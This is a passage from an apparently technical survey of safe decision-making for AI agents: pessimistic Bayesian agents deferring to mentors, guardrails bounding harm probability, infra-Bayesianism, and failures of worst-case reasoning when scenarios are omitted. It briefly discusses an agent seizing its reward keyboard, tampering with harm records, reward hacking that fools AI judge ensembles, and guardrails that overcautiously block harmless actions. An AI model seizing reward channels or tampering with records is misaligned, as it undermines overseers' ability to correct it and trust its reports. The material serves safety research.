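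Like the theorem against Bayesian imitators in the previous section, the proof uses a hypothesis that switches after an unprecedented event. This hypothesis is a copy of the true world model, except that it predicts a reward of zero forever once *E* happens. Because a program can recognize *E*, the copy is also on the agent's list, and *c*_E is the copy's prior divided by the true model's prior. As before, the ratio of their weights can't change until *E* happens. This switch restrains the agent, whereas the earlier one allowed a reward-seeking agent to misbehave.

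The copy also has to stay in the plausible set. The models left out have a combined probability below 1 − β, so the copy is in the set whenever its posterior is above 1 − β. Its posterior is *c*_E times the true model's, and the chance that the true model's posterior ever drops to 1/*k* of its prior is at most 1/*k*, which gives the bound. As long as the copy is in the set, any policy that would cause *E* at the next step has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers any policy whose worst-case value is positive.

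This bound is of little use unless β is very close to 1. The product *c*_E*w*(μ) is the copy's prior. If that is one in a million, the bound at β = 99% is far below zero and guarantees nothing. To be 99% sure that the agent won't cause *E*, its designers would need a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true model has a high probability by the time the agent takes over. This can make up for a small *w*(μ) but not for a small *c*_E, because experience without *E* doesn't change that ratio.

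The theorem also applies to good events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will not cause the first fire at the water plant or the first use of a better filter, because both are unprecedented.

Cohen and Hutter suggest informally that pessimism could also discourage an agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose operators type the reward at a keyboard. In one model, the reward is whatever number someone types, and in another, it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set gives this plan no more than its value under the satisfaction model, which is presumably low.

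### Deferring to a mentor

When every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent lets a mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition. The mentor can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. In the bottom row of the water example, the mentor might pick the usual chemical. If rewards keep coming, the bad-batch model becomes less probable and the agent can act for itself again.

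With the zero condition alone, an agent at β = 80% would use the usual chemical forever and learn nothing about the new one. So the agent also defers when the mentor might do much better. At each step it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and computes how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. If it draws the normal model and a mentor who always uses the new chemical, it compares 0.9 with 0.6 plus the random amount. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers after 15% of such draws.

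Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy approaches or exceeds that of the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. These results hold only in the limit and don't indicate how long this takes. They also measure value from the agent's current situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that, by such a standard, an agent already caught in an inescapable trap counts as a success, since nobody could do better from there.

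*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives rates at which a related agent relies on its mentor. This agent averages over its world models instead of taking the minimum. It is cautious because it can never rule out that a new event will bring a very low reward, −*L*, from then on. If *L* is 10,000, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that lowers the expected value by 10. When the value falls to −1 or below, the agent hands control to the mentor. It does this for safety on only a constant number of steps, but exploring with the mentor's help takes on the order of *T*^(2/3) log *T* of the first *T* steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 14% of the first million steps and 0.3% of the first trillion.

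### The coin-flip example

A very pessimistic agent does not necessarily end up copying its mentor. Cohen and Hutter, who wondered whether it would, give a counterexample in which the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. Whatever β is, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run. To keep up with the mentor, its discounted future reward must stay close to 0.75 or above, even when it is about to pick tails. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating tails and heads from there would be worth only 0.74, because early rewards count for more.

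An observer who tests whether the choices come from a fair coin will therefore eventually become 99% sure that they don't. If the mentor had made every choice, this would probably never have happened. But the event is unprecedented, so the agent is unlikely to cause it at a high enough β. Together, the two theorems imply that the mentor will probably make the toss that finally convinces the observer. A mentor who would never cause a disaster alone might still cause one after the agent has changed the situation, and the precedent theorem does not protect against that.

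Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to do modestly better than human mentors on real tasks too, because people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have seen. This argument is informal, and they prove only that the agent will eventually do at least as well as the mentor.

### What the guarantees assume

The agent's list must include the true world model, an assumption called realizability. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless if the list contains every computable world model, but no agent could then compute its posterior in practice. A short list makes the posterior easy to compute but is much more likely to omit the true model.

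Planning is a separate obstacle, because their algorithm for approximating the agent goes through every possible history up to a planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. With only two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, that makes more than 10^400 histories.

The real rewards must also never fall below some positive number. The agent then keeps collecting evidence against models in which reward has stopped, so the zero condition occurs only a finite number of times. Designers can often meet this requirement by shifting the reward scale so that zero stands for something worse than any real outcome.

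Finally, the mentor has to be available whenever the agent asks. Human oversight usually requires a supervisor to recognize a dangerous plan and step in, but the plan may be too complicated to spot. Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to choose actions, and a person is unlikely to carry out a plan that complicated by accident.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar set in a guardrail that checks the actions another system proposes. They compare the set to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which one. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the right member sees, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as that member's. The guardrail therefore rejects an action if any theory in the set gives it a probability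 of harm above some limit.

A theory is in the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. In the water example, the corrosion model is included if α is at most 7/97, or 7.2%, and the bad-batch model if α is at most 3%. A smaller α makes the guardrail more cautious. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every step, so the highest estimate is always a valid upper bound.

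The pessimistic imitator uses the same kind of set. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If one model predicts that a person goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, and another predicts 40% and 60%, the imitator goes left 40% of the time, goes right 30% and asks for help 30%. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so the probability of asking approaches zero. They know of no practical way to approximate this imitator.

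Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had a known list of ten zeros and ones, and its average reward was the number of ones it shared with a hidden list. The agent favored arms that it expected to give high rewards. If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. An episode also ended after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared their guardrail with two others. One averaged the estimates of harm over the posterior, and the other used the true probability of harm, which a real guardrail would not have.

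- With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, even when the limit on harm was fairly high. There were few explosions and little reward.
- With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more reward up to a point, but at a limit of 10% early explosions began to cut its earnings.
- With α in between, the results were close to those of the guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

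Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at a limit of 10%, because the risk accumulates over steps. If each step carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 93%.

The theorem is little help in choosing α here. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. At larger values of α, the guardrail still overestimated harm much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for actions that weren't very dangerous. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually led to an underestimate. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behavior.

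Theories can also differ in what they count as harm. One might predict when harm occurs and another when someone records it. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so data can't favor either. A small enough α is likely to keep both in the set until the recording first fails. If the theory about actual harm also treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt at it.

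### Asking for help without a posterior

An agent with no help and no prior knowledge can't be safe in general. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't work out which is which by reasoning. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A mentor can solve it, but the agent still needs to know when to ask.

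*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the posterior with a measure of similarity. It assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with any extra risk at most proportional to the distance between the two. The agent observes only what the mentor does when asked, never the probability of catastrophe, so it behaves the same whatever those probabilities are, and its guarantee covers every pattern of risk that fits the assumption.

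Similarity between situations is not enough by itself to keep an agent safe. Suppose the possible situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a risk of up to 0.005%. Knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about one in 77,000, while the mentor is never in danger. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if the share of steps on which an agent asks tends to zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

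The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn by standard methods if no mistake were catastrophic. The agent then follows a standard learning algorithm but asks for help whenever the mentor has never chosen the proposed action in a similar enough situation. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity test keeps each one small. As the number of steps grows, both the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero.

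The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to tasks in which actions have lasting effects and the agent also has to earn reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows a separate path, so falling into a trap counts in full. If *n* numbers describe each situation, both the total regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

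Ignoring other factors, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls to 10% after 10,000 steps when *n* is 1, but only after 10²² steps when *n* is 10. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which nobody knows how to do for complex situations. It avoids the posterior but still needs realizability, since the mentor's policy has to belong to the class the agent knows.

A mentor may not always be available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can instead decline to act, which always earns zero. If it acts, it follows an existing policy that works well in familiar situations but could do unlimited damage elsewhere. The reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar, so the agent can safely explore nearby ones. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region, which is larger for longer tasks, and stops acting wherever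 the evidence shows harm. If situations come independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero.

This method fails if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent learns nothing by declining, and acting once to find out could lose as much value as the agent would gain over the whole task. The method also needs an option known to be harmless, which the water program lacks because it has to use one of the two chemicals.

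## Sets that describe part of the world: infra-Bayesianism

Most of the guarantees in the last section hold only if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as an attempt to weaken this assumption.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained why the assumption is unrealistic. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, and often other agents that are just as complex, so none of the agent's hypotheses can describe the world exactly. Self-reference is also a problem, because an agent that learned of a prediction about its next action could do the opposite.

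A Bayesian agent that lacks the true hypothesis can become very confident in a false one. Suppose it considers only two payout rates for a slot machine, 30% and 60%, and the true rate is 50%. The 60% hypothesis fits the data better, so after watching a thousand plays the agent is almost certain of it. It then prefers a play worth 0.5 on average to a sure payment of 0.55.

### Hypotheses with gaps

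An infra-Bayesian hypothesis specifies some regularities and leaves the rest unspecified. In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is zero. Its credal set contains every distribution that makes this certain, whatever happens to the odd-numbered bits. The odd-numbered bits could be coin flips or the output of a process that no computer could reproduce.

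A Bayesian agent could average over this set, but it would then have definite predictions about the odd bits and would bet on them. A maximin agent with this hypothesis declines any such bet, because some distribution in the set makes it lose. The set has no nominal model at its center, and the hypothesis has to match the true world only in the respects it covers.

When an agent chooses actions, a hypothesis assigns a credal set to each action. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls traffic lights. Residents drive to either the beach or the cinema, and both routes cross a third road. The program can learn the expected total number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road, both of which are constant. But the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. Each hypothesis therefore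 fixes these two expected values and leaves the split open.

Suppose there are 1,000 leisure trips and 400 trips on the third road, and the lights at both crossings repeat every 60 seconds. The total waiting time is then:

| Red light for leisure drivers | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s on the beach route, 40 s on the cinema route | 10,000 s | 20,000 s |
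| 30 s on both routes | 13,500 s | 13,500 s |

With equal lights, the split has no effect on the total, so the program can guarantee 13,500 seconds without predicting where people will go.

### Infradistributions and updating

An agent with a credal set can abandon a good plan for no good reason if it handles new evidence in the obvious way, which is to update each distribution in the set separately and then apply maximin again.

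Suppose a market seller will face either tourists or locals tomorrow and has no probability for either case. The chance of rain is 50% in both cases. On a dry day the seller offers souvenirs, which earn 10 from tourists and 2 from locals. On a rainy day the seller chooses between vegetables, which earn 0 from tourists and 6 from locals, and umbrellas, which earn 4 from tourists and 2 from locals.

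| Plan for rain | Average with tourists | Average with locals | Worst case in advance | Worst case on a rainy day alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Umbrellas | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In advance, vegetables are the better plan, because they make up for how little locals spend on a dry day. But if it rains and the seller considers only the rainy day, umbrellas look better, so the seller switches, even though the rain is no evidence of who is coming.

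Kosoy and Appel solve this by attaching two numbers to each distribution μ. One is a weight λ, and the other is an offset *b*, which records value from branches that the evidence has ruled out. If *f* is the payoff, the value is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]+b$$

An infradistribution is a set of these weighted and offset distributions, and its value for a policy is the lowest value that any member gives. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every weight is 1 and every offset is 0. When the agent observes an event, each member changes as follows:

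$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)f]\big)$$

Here *L* is 1 in the histories where the event happens and 0 in the others. The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible. The second part takes what the agent would have earned in the histories that have been ruled out and adds it to the offset.

When it rains, the seller's "tourists" distribution gets an offset of 5, half of the 10 from a dry day, the "locals" distribution gets an offset of 1, and rainy-day earnings count at half weight. Vegetables are then worth 5 with tourists and 4 with locals, while umbrellas are worth 7 with tourists and 2 with locals. These values are the same as when the seller planned in advance, so the seller keeps to the plan. A final step rescales all the values so that a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1 again, which doesn't change the ranking.

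The weights also preserve how well each distribution predicted the evidence. If one distribution assigned the observed event a probability of 50% and another assigned it 1%, later payoffs count fifty times as much under the first. With a single distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

The disadvantage is that the offsets depend on the payoffs and on what the agent would have done in the other branches, so the agent's beliefs are no longer separate from its goals. Robust Markov decision processes use rectangularity to avoid tracking these offsets. A rectangular set would let the seller face tourists if it rained and locals if it didn't, or the reverse, so the dry day wouldn't affect what to sell in the rain.

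### Mixtures and unions

An agent with several hypotheses can combine them in two ways. In a mixture, each hypothesis *i* has a credal set *C*ᵢ and a probability *w*ᵢ, and the agent averages the worst-case values. In a union, the hypotheses have no probabilities, and the agent takes the worst case over all of them:

$$\text{mixture: }\ \sum_i w_i\min_{P\in C_i}\mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi)]\qquad\qquad \text{union: }\ \min_i\ \min_{P\in C_i}\mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi)]$$

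The difference is clearest with a doom hypothesis, under which nothing the agent does has any value.

| Action | Normal | Doom | Union | Mixture with 10% doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

The agent can't rank the actions with a union, but it can with a mixture, because doom then adds the same amount, here zero, to the value of each action and so doesn't affect the choice. The agent prefers A even if doom has a probability of 99%, because 0.01 is more than 0.005.

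An agent with a mixture still uses maximin over a single plausible set. The set contains every distribution that results from picking one distribution from each hypothesis's credal set and averaging them with the mixture's weights. In the table, every scenario in the mixture's set has a 10% chance of doom, while the union's set includes a scenario in which doom is certain.

This distinction matters for a common objection to worst-case reasoning, which is that anyone might die of a stroke in the next few seconds, but it would be absurd to choose a policy by how well it does in that case. Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses, and one of them can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. The agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly, so it assumes the worst only about what it has no way of knowing.

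A similar objection involves a meteor that might hit at any moment. If the meteor makes all actions worthless, it is a doom hypothesis and doesn't affect the agent's choice under a mixture. But some actions, such as saying goodbye to one's family, might keep a little value. Suppose working is worth 1 normally and 0 if the meteor hits, while saying goodbye is worth 0.2 normally and 0.1 if it hits. With a union, the agent only ever says goodbye, while with a mixture, it works unless the meteor's probability is above 89%. It might still take a small precaution. A phone call that loses 0.001 normally and gains 0.1 if the meteor hits is worthwhile once the probability is above about 1%.

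So the objection is correct for unions but much weaker for mixtures. However, with a mixture, the agent ignores only harms that its choice doesn't affect. Suppose a hypothesis with 1% probability implies that action A loses 100, while B still earns 0.5. Then A is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, and the agent chooses B. A very large harm can determine the agent's choice even at a low probability, as it can for an ordinary expected-value maximizer.

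A mixture also needs probabilities for the hypotheses, although the reason for using sets was to avoid probabilities. One defense is that the probabilities and the worst case cover different kinds of uncertainty. A designer could start with precise hypotheses that are too complex to compute, give the simpler ones more weight, and replace each with a manageable set that contains it. The probabilities then apply to the regularities that the hypotheses describe, and the worst case applies only to the details they leave out. But the designer still has to decide which uncertainties go inside a hypothesis and which go between hypotheses, and the agent's behavior depends heavily on this decision.

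### What counts as learning

Whether something is unknowable depends on the hypothesis. Suppose an agent has to predict coin flips, and two hypotheses allow the same range of probabilities for the next flip. Under the first, the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, so the agent can use past flips to estimate it and improve its predictions. Under the second, the bias can change in any way before every flip, so past flips don't help.

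For this reason, infra-Bayesian theory measures regret differently from the theories in earlier sections. The standard is the best guarantee available to someone who knew the true hypothesis, instead of the best policy for the true scenario. Over *N* rounds, the regret is

$$N\,\max_a\ \min_{P\in H(a)}\mathbb{E}_P[r]\ -\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\Big]$$

Here *H*(*a*) is the credal set that the hypothesis assigns to action *a*, and *r* is the reward. The second minimum is taken over every way ν the world could behave under the hypothesis, including ways that depend on the agent's past actions.

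In the traffic example, the program has low regret if the total waiting time is close to the lowest total it could have guaranteed had it known how many trips people make. If everyone happens to go to the beach, lights set for beach traffic would do better, but failing to set them that way doesn't count as regret.

This makes the standard easier to meet, but it isn't trivial, because several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, if all bits are zero, then all even-numbered bits are zero too. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an agent with low regret under all its hypotheses must earn about as much as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers.

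They don't measure regret against the best action in hindsight, a common benchmark for adversarial problems, because in some robust Markov decision processes that regret must grow exponentially with the length of the task.

Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than *T*^*p*, where *T* is the number of rounds and *p* is less than 1. The average regret per round then approaches zero. For example, if regret grows in proportion to the square root of *T*, the average falls to a tenth when the number of rounds increases a hundredfold.

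Some sets of hypotheses are not learnable in this sense. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a prediction problem in which the learner can give several answers at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the right answer and contains none that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over *N* rounds is either constant, proportional to √*N*, or proportional to *N*, depending on the set of hypotheses. If it is proportional to *N*, the learner keeps making mistakes at a roughly constant rate.

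### Which sets are easy to learn

Kosoy's 2024 thesis is about bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, or "arms", and each round starts afresh. Its algorithm keeps all the hypotheses that still fit the data and picks the one with the highest worst-case value. It then repeats the best action under that hypothesis until the average outcome rules out many of the remaining hypotheses.

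The algorithm is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about whatever that hypothesis leaves unspecified. Optimism does no lasting harm in a bandit because a bad choice affects only the rounds in which the agent makes it. In a world with inescapable traps, optimism could be disastrous. Pessimistic Bayesian agents, which are meant for such worlds, apply the worst case across hypotheses.

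With finitely many outcomes, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than

$$\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^{2}\,\sqrt{D_W\,N}$$

The number of actions doesn't appear, so it can be infinite. The other quantities describe the hypotheses and their credal sets:

- *D*_Z is the number of dimensions of the space of hypotheses. In the traffic example, it reflects the two unknown totals.
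- *D*_W is the number of independent conditions that a hypothesis places on the outcomes.
- *R* depends on how the conditions vary with the hypothesis and is similar to a condition number, which measures how much errors can grow in a calculation.
- *S* depends on the angle at which a credal set meets the edge of the space of all distributions.

The angle matters because the worst case usually lies at the edge. If a line meets the edge at 30 degrees, shifting the line slightly moves the meeting point twice as far as the line itself. At 1 degree, the point moves 57 times as far as the line, so a small error in the set can cause a large error in the worst case.

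Some natural sets don't have this problem. In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor treats a patient with three possible symptoms. Studies show how the treatment affects the first symptom, and how it affects the third given the other two, but nobody can predict the second. The doctor's hypothesis therefore fixes some conditional probabilities and leaves others open, and *S* is 1 for hypotheses of this kind.

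Regret can also grow much more slowly, in proportion to log *N*, if there is a gap between hypotheses. A gap means that whenever a false hypothesis would lead the agent to take a bad action, the outcomes it allows for that action differ from those the true hypothesis allows by at least a fixed amount. By taking the action, the agent soon learns that the hypothesis is false.

The square-root bound requires flat credal sets, meaning sets defined by equations. "Leisure trips average 1,000" gives a flat set, but "leisure trips average at least 1,000" doesn't. Kosoy reports that simple problems in which each hypothesis is an inequality about the reward often have poor regret bounds. This is likely because an observed average can determine the constant in an equation, but can only rule out values on one side for the constant in an inequality.

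The agent also needs to observe more than its reward. If it observes only a single-number reward, a flat set either fixes the average reward exactly or allows any average. A traffic program should therefore count the cars on each road as well as measure the total waiting time.

Appel and Kosoy developed a more general theory, which measures how much regret an agent could suffer under hypotheses that are hard to distinguish from its current beliefs. This quantity shrinks as the allowed difference between the hypotheses and those beliefs gets smaller. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of the allowed difference, and the agent can estimate outcomes well enough, the problem is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can learn the problem. In some cases, the upper and lower bounds on regret are far apart. For example, when the quantity shrinks with the square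 root of the difference, the upper bound is about *T*^(3/4) and the lower bound is about *T*^(1/2).

The method for estimating outcomes works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's predictions when they don't fit the hypothesis. The market sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the predictions kept failing to fit a true hypothesis, its bettor would keep making money. That is impossible in the long run, so the predictions must come to fit every true hypothesis.

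The market's predictions can fit the true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose the hypothesis implies only that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, and the actual average is 0.8. The market could keep predicting 0.9 without contradicting the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

For the flat sets in Kosoy's thesis, the new theory reduces the factor *D*_Z² in the bound to *D*_Z, which makes the bound ten times lower when the hypotheses have ten dimensions. For robust Markov decision processes with a fixed number of steps per episode, it gives regret that grows as *T*^(1/2), where *T* is the number of episodes, compared with *T*^(2/3) in earlier work. The proof of this second result uses sets defined by inequalities, so inequalities don't always prevent fast learning.

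The improvement for robust Markov decision processes may appear only after many episodes, because the new bound grows faster with the number of states. For a task with 10 states and 4 actions, the new bound becomes the better one only after about 40 million episodes, assuming rewards are on the same scale and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same dependence on *T*.

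### A working agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent. It stores only the corners of its infradistribution, since the worst case always occurs at one of them, and the update rule never creates new corners. Given a single distribution, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts. It also chose the best policy in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's payoff depends on a prediction of its choice.

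In one test, each of two arms gave a reward of 1 with a probability that could change at every step in an unknown way. This probability was always between 30% and 70% for the first arm and between 40% and 80% for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first.

The researchers compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one combination of chances. An agent certain that the chances were 70% for the first arm and 40% for the second would choose the first arm. If the true chances were 30% and 80%, it would lose 0.5 per step compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent could lose at most 0.3.

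Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed chances would also choose the second arm, since that arm's average chance of paying out is 60% and the first arm's is 50%. The test therefore shows that some priors lead to bad choices, but not that the infra-Bayesian agent does better than a Bayesian agent with a sensible prior. A weakness of the infra-Bayesian agent is that it would never switch to the first arm, even if that arm paid more for a long time, because under its hypothesis past payouts are no evidence about future ones.

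In the other main test, the agent could learn. One arm gave a reward of 1 with 70% probability and the other with 30% probability, but the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the 70% arm was also a trap that sometimes caused a catastrophe, with a reward of −1,000. The published figures imply that each run had 100 steps and that each pull of the trap had a 1% chance of catastrophe.

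The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm paid more but combined the safe and risky worlds in a union. The greedy Bayesian agents, which always chose the arm with the highest expected reward, gave the risky worlds a probability of either 99% or 1%. Regret here is the loss compared with the best policy for the actual world.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
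|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Making the agent with the badly wrong prior explore more through Thompson sampling hardly helped. Its catastrophe rate was still 64.5%.

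When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did almost as badly as possible without a catastrophe. Pulling the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a median regret of 39.6 means the agent typically pulled it on 99 of the 100 steps. It learned which arm had the higher average reward, then avoided that arm because it might be a trap. The Bayesian agent with the right prior typically pulled the worse arm only once. Its expected regret in a risky world was about 600, but because such worlds were rare, this added only about 6 to its average regret.

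The agent's performance in safe worlds was still close to perfect by the infra-Bayesian standard. Its single hypothesis allowed both kinds of world, and the best reward it could guarantee under that hypothesis was 0.3 per step, which the worse arm yields. The agent had no reason to find out whether the world was safe, because its designers had treated the answer as unknowable. If they had given it a mixture that assigned 99% probability to safe worlds and 1% to risky ones, it would have behaved exactly like the Bayesian agent with the same prior.

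## When the set leaves out what happens

Any set of plausible scenarios can leave out what actually happens. This is true even of an infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses, which can leave details of the world open. If the set leaves out what happens, the worst-case guarantee may fail, and the agent can't tell from its own calculation whether the guarantee has failed.

### Three kinds of omission

A grower can plant tomatoes outdoors, plant them in a greenhouse, or plant potatoes. Outdoor tomatoes earn 10, and a frost subtracts 50. Greenhouse tomatoes earn 7 and survive any frost, but hail breaks the glass and subtracts 50. Potatoes earn 5 in all weather. The grower's set can be too narrow in three ways:

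| Omission | Plausible set | Truth | Choice | Worst-case value | Real expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius too small | Frost up to 4% | Frost 20% | Outdoors | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong kind of variation | Any chance of frost, but no hail | Hail 10% | Greenhouse | 7 | 2 |
| Shared error | Five forecasts of frost, from 1% to 4%, all using one badly placed thermometer | Frost 20% | Outdoors | 8 | 0 |

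Each mistake needs a different repair. In the first, widening the range is enough, because the grower gives up on outdoor tomatoes once a frost risk above 6% is plausible. In the second, widening the range of frost only makes the greenhouse look better by comparison. Widening a Kullback-Leibler ball around past records doesn't help either, because the ball never includes outcomes that nobody has recorded. In the third, the spread of the forecasts measures only their disagreement, not the full uncertainty, and a sixth forecast wouldn't help if it relied on the same thermometer.

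The worst-case value reflects none of this, because the grower computes it only from scenarios in the set. In the first row, outdoor tomatoes have a worst-case value of 8 whether the real risk of frost is 2% or 20%. Choosing the set with the highest worst-case value would even favor leaving scenarios out, since removing one can never lower the value.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved this for errors shared by a panel of AI judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those that accurate judges would give an answer that much better. No calculation based only on the scores, such as their average, minimum or disagreement, can tell the two cases apart. That requires outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer.

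### The selection argument

If one option in a hundred has a disaster that the set leaves out, the chance of choosing such an option might seem to be 1%. That is true of a random choice, but a maximin agent selects, and selection can raise the chance a great deal. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value in its set.
2. The omitted scenarios would hurt some policies more than others.
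3. The policies they would hurt tend to look better within the set.
4. The more policies the agent compares, the more extreme the winner is.

It follows that a wider search makes the agent more likely to choose a policy whose bad scenario is missing.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 options, and 10 of them can lead to a disaster that the scenario set omits. If whatever causes the disaster also raises the worst-case values of those 10 above all the others, the agent is certain to pick one of them. If the disaster is unrelated to worst-case value, the chance is 1%. The table shows cases in between, assuming that worst-case values follow a normal distribution with a higher average for the disaster options, which make up 1% of the total in every column.

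| Average advantage of disaster options | 100 options | 1,000 options | 1,000,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 standard deviation | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| 2 standard deviations | 32% | 67% | 99% |

The argument therefore depends on the third premise. One reason to expect it to hold is that most precautions have a downside. Suppose the grower could protect the greenhouse with netting that costs 1. If the set has no hail in it, the netting lowers the worst-case value from 7 to 6, so the grower won't buy it, however common hail really is. An agent that searches thoroughly will likewise leave out any precaution that lowers a plan's value in every scenario in the set and helps only in omitted ones, because it will find the version of the plan without that precaution.

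But the premise can also be false, because an omitted harm may be unrelated to how good a policy looks. Searching more then doesn't make the agent any more likely to choose a policy that causes it. A harm that affects all policies equally doesn't change the choice. Policies that look better can even be less vulnerable to the omitted harm. For example, a warehouse that keeps spare stock because its planner considered floods is also better prepared for a fire that the planner forgot. In the trap bandit, looking good and being harmful were linked by design, because the arm with the higher reward was also the trap.

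The size of the errors matters too. Afrin and Shihab consider an agent that picks the highest-scoring of *K* candidates. If the scoring errors have a standard deviation of *s* and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the winner's average overrating is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\ln K}$$

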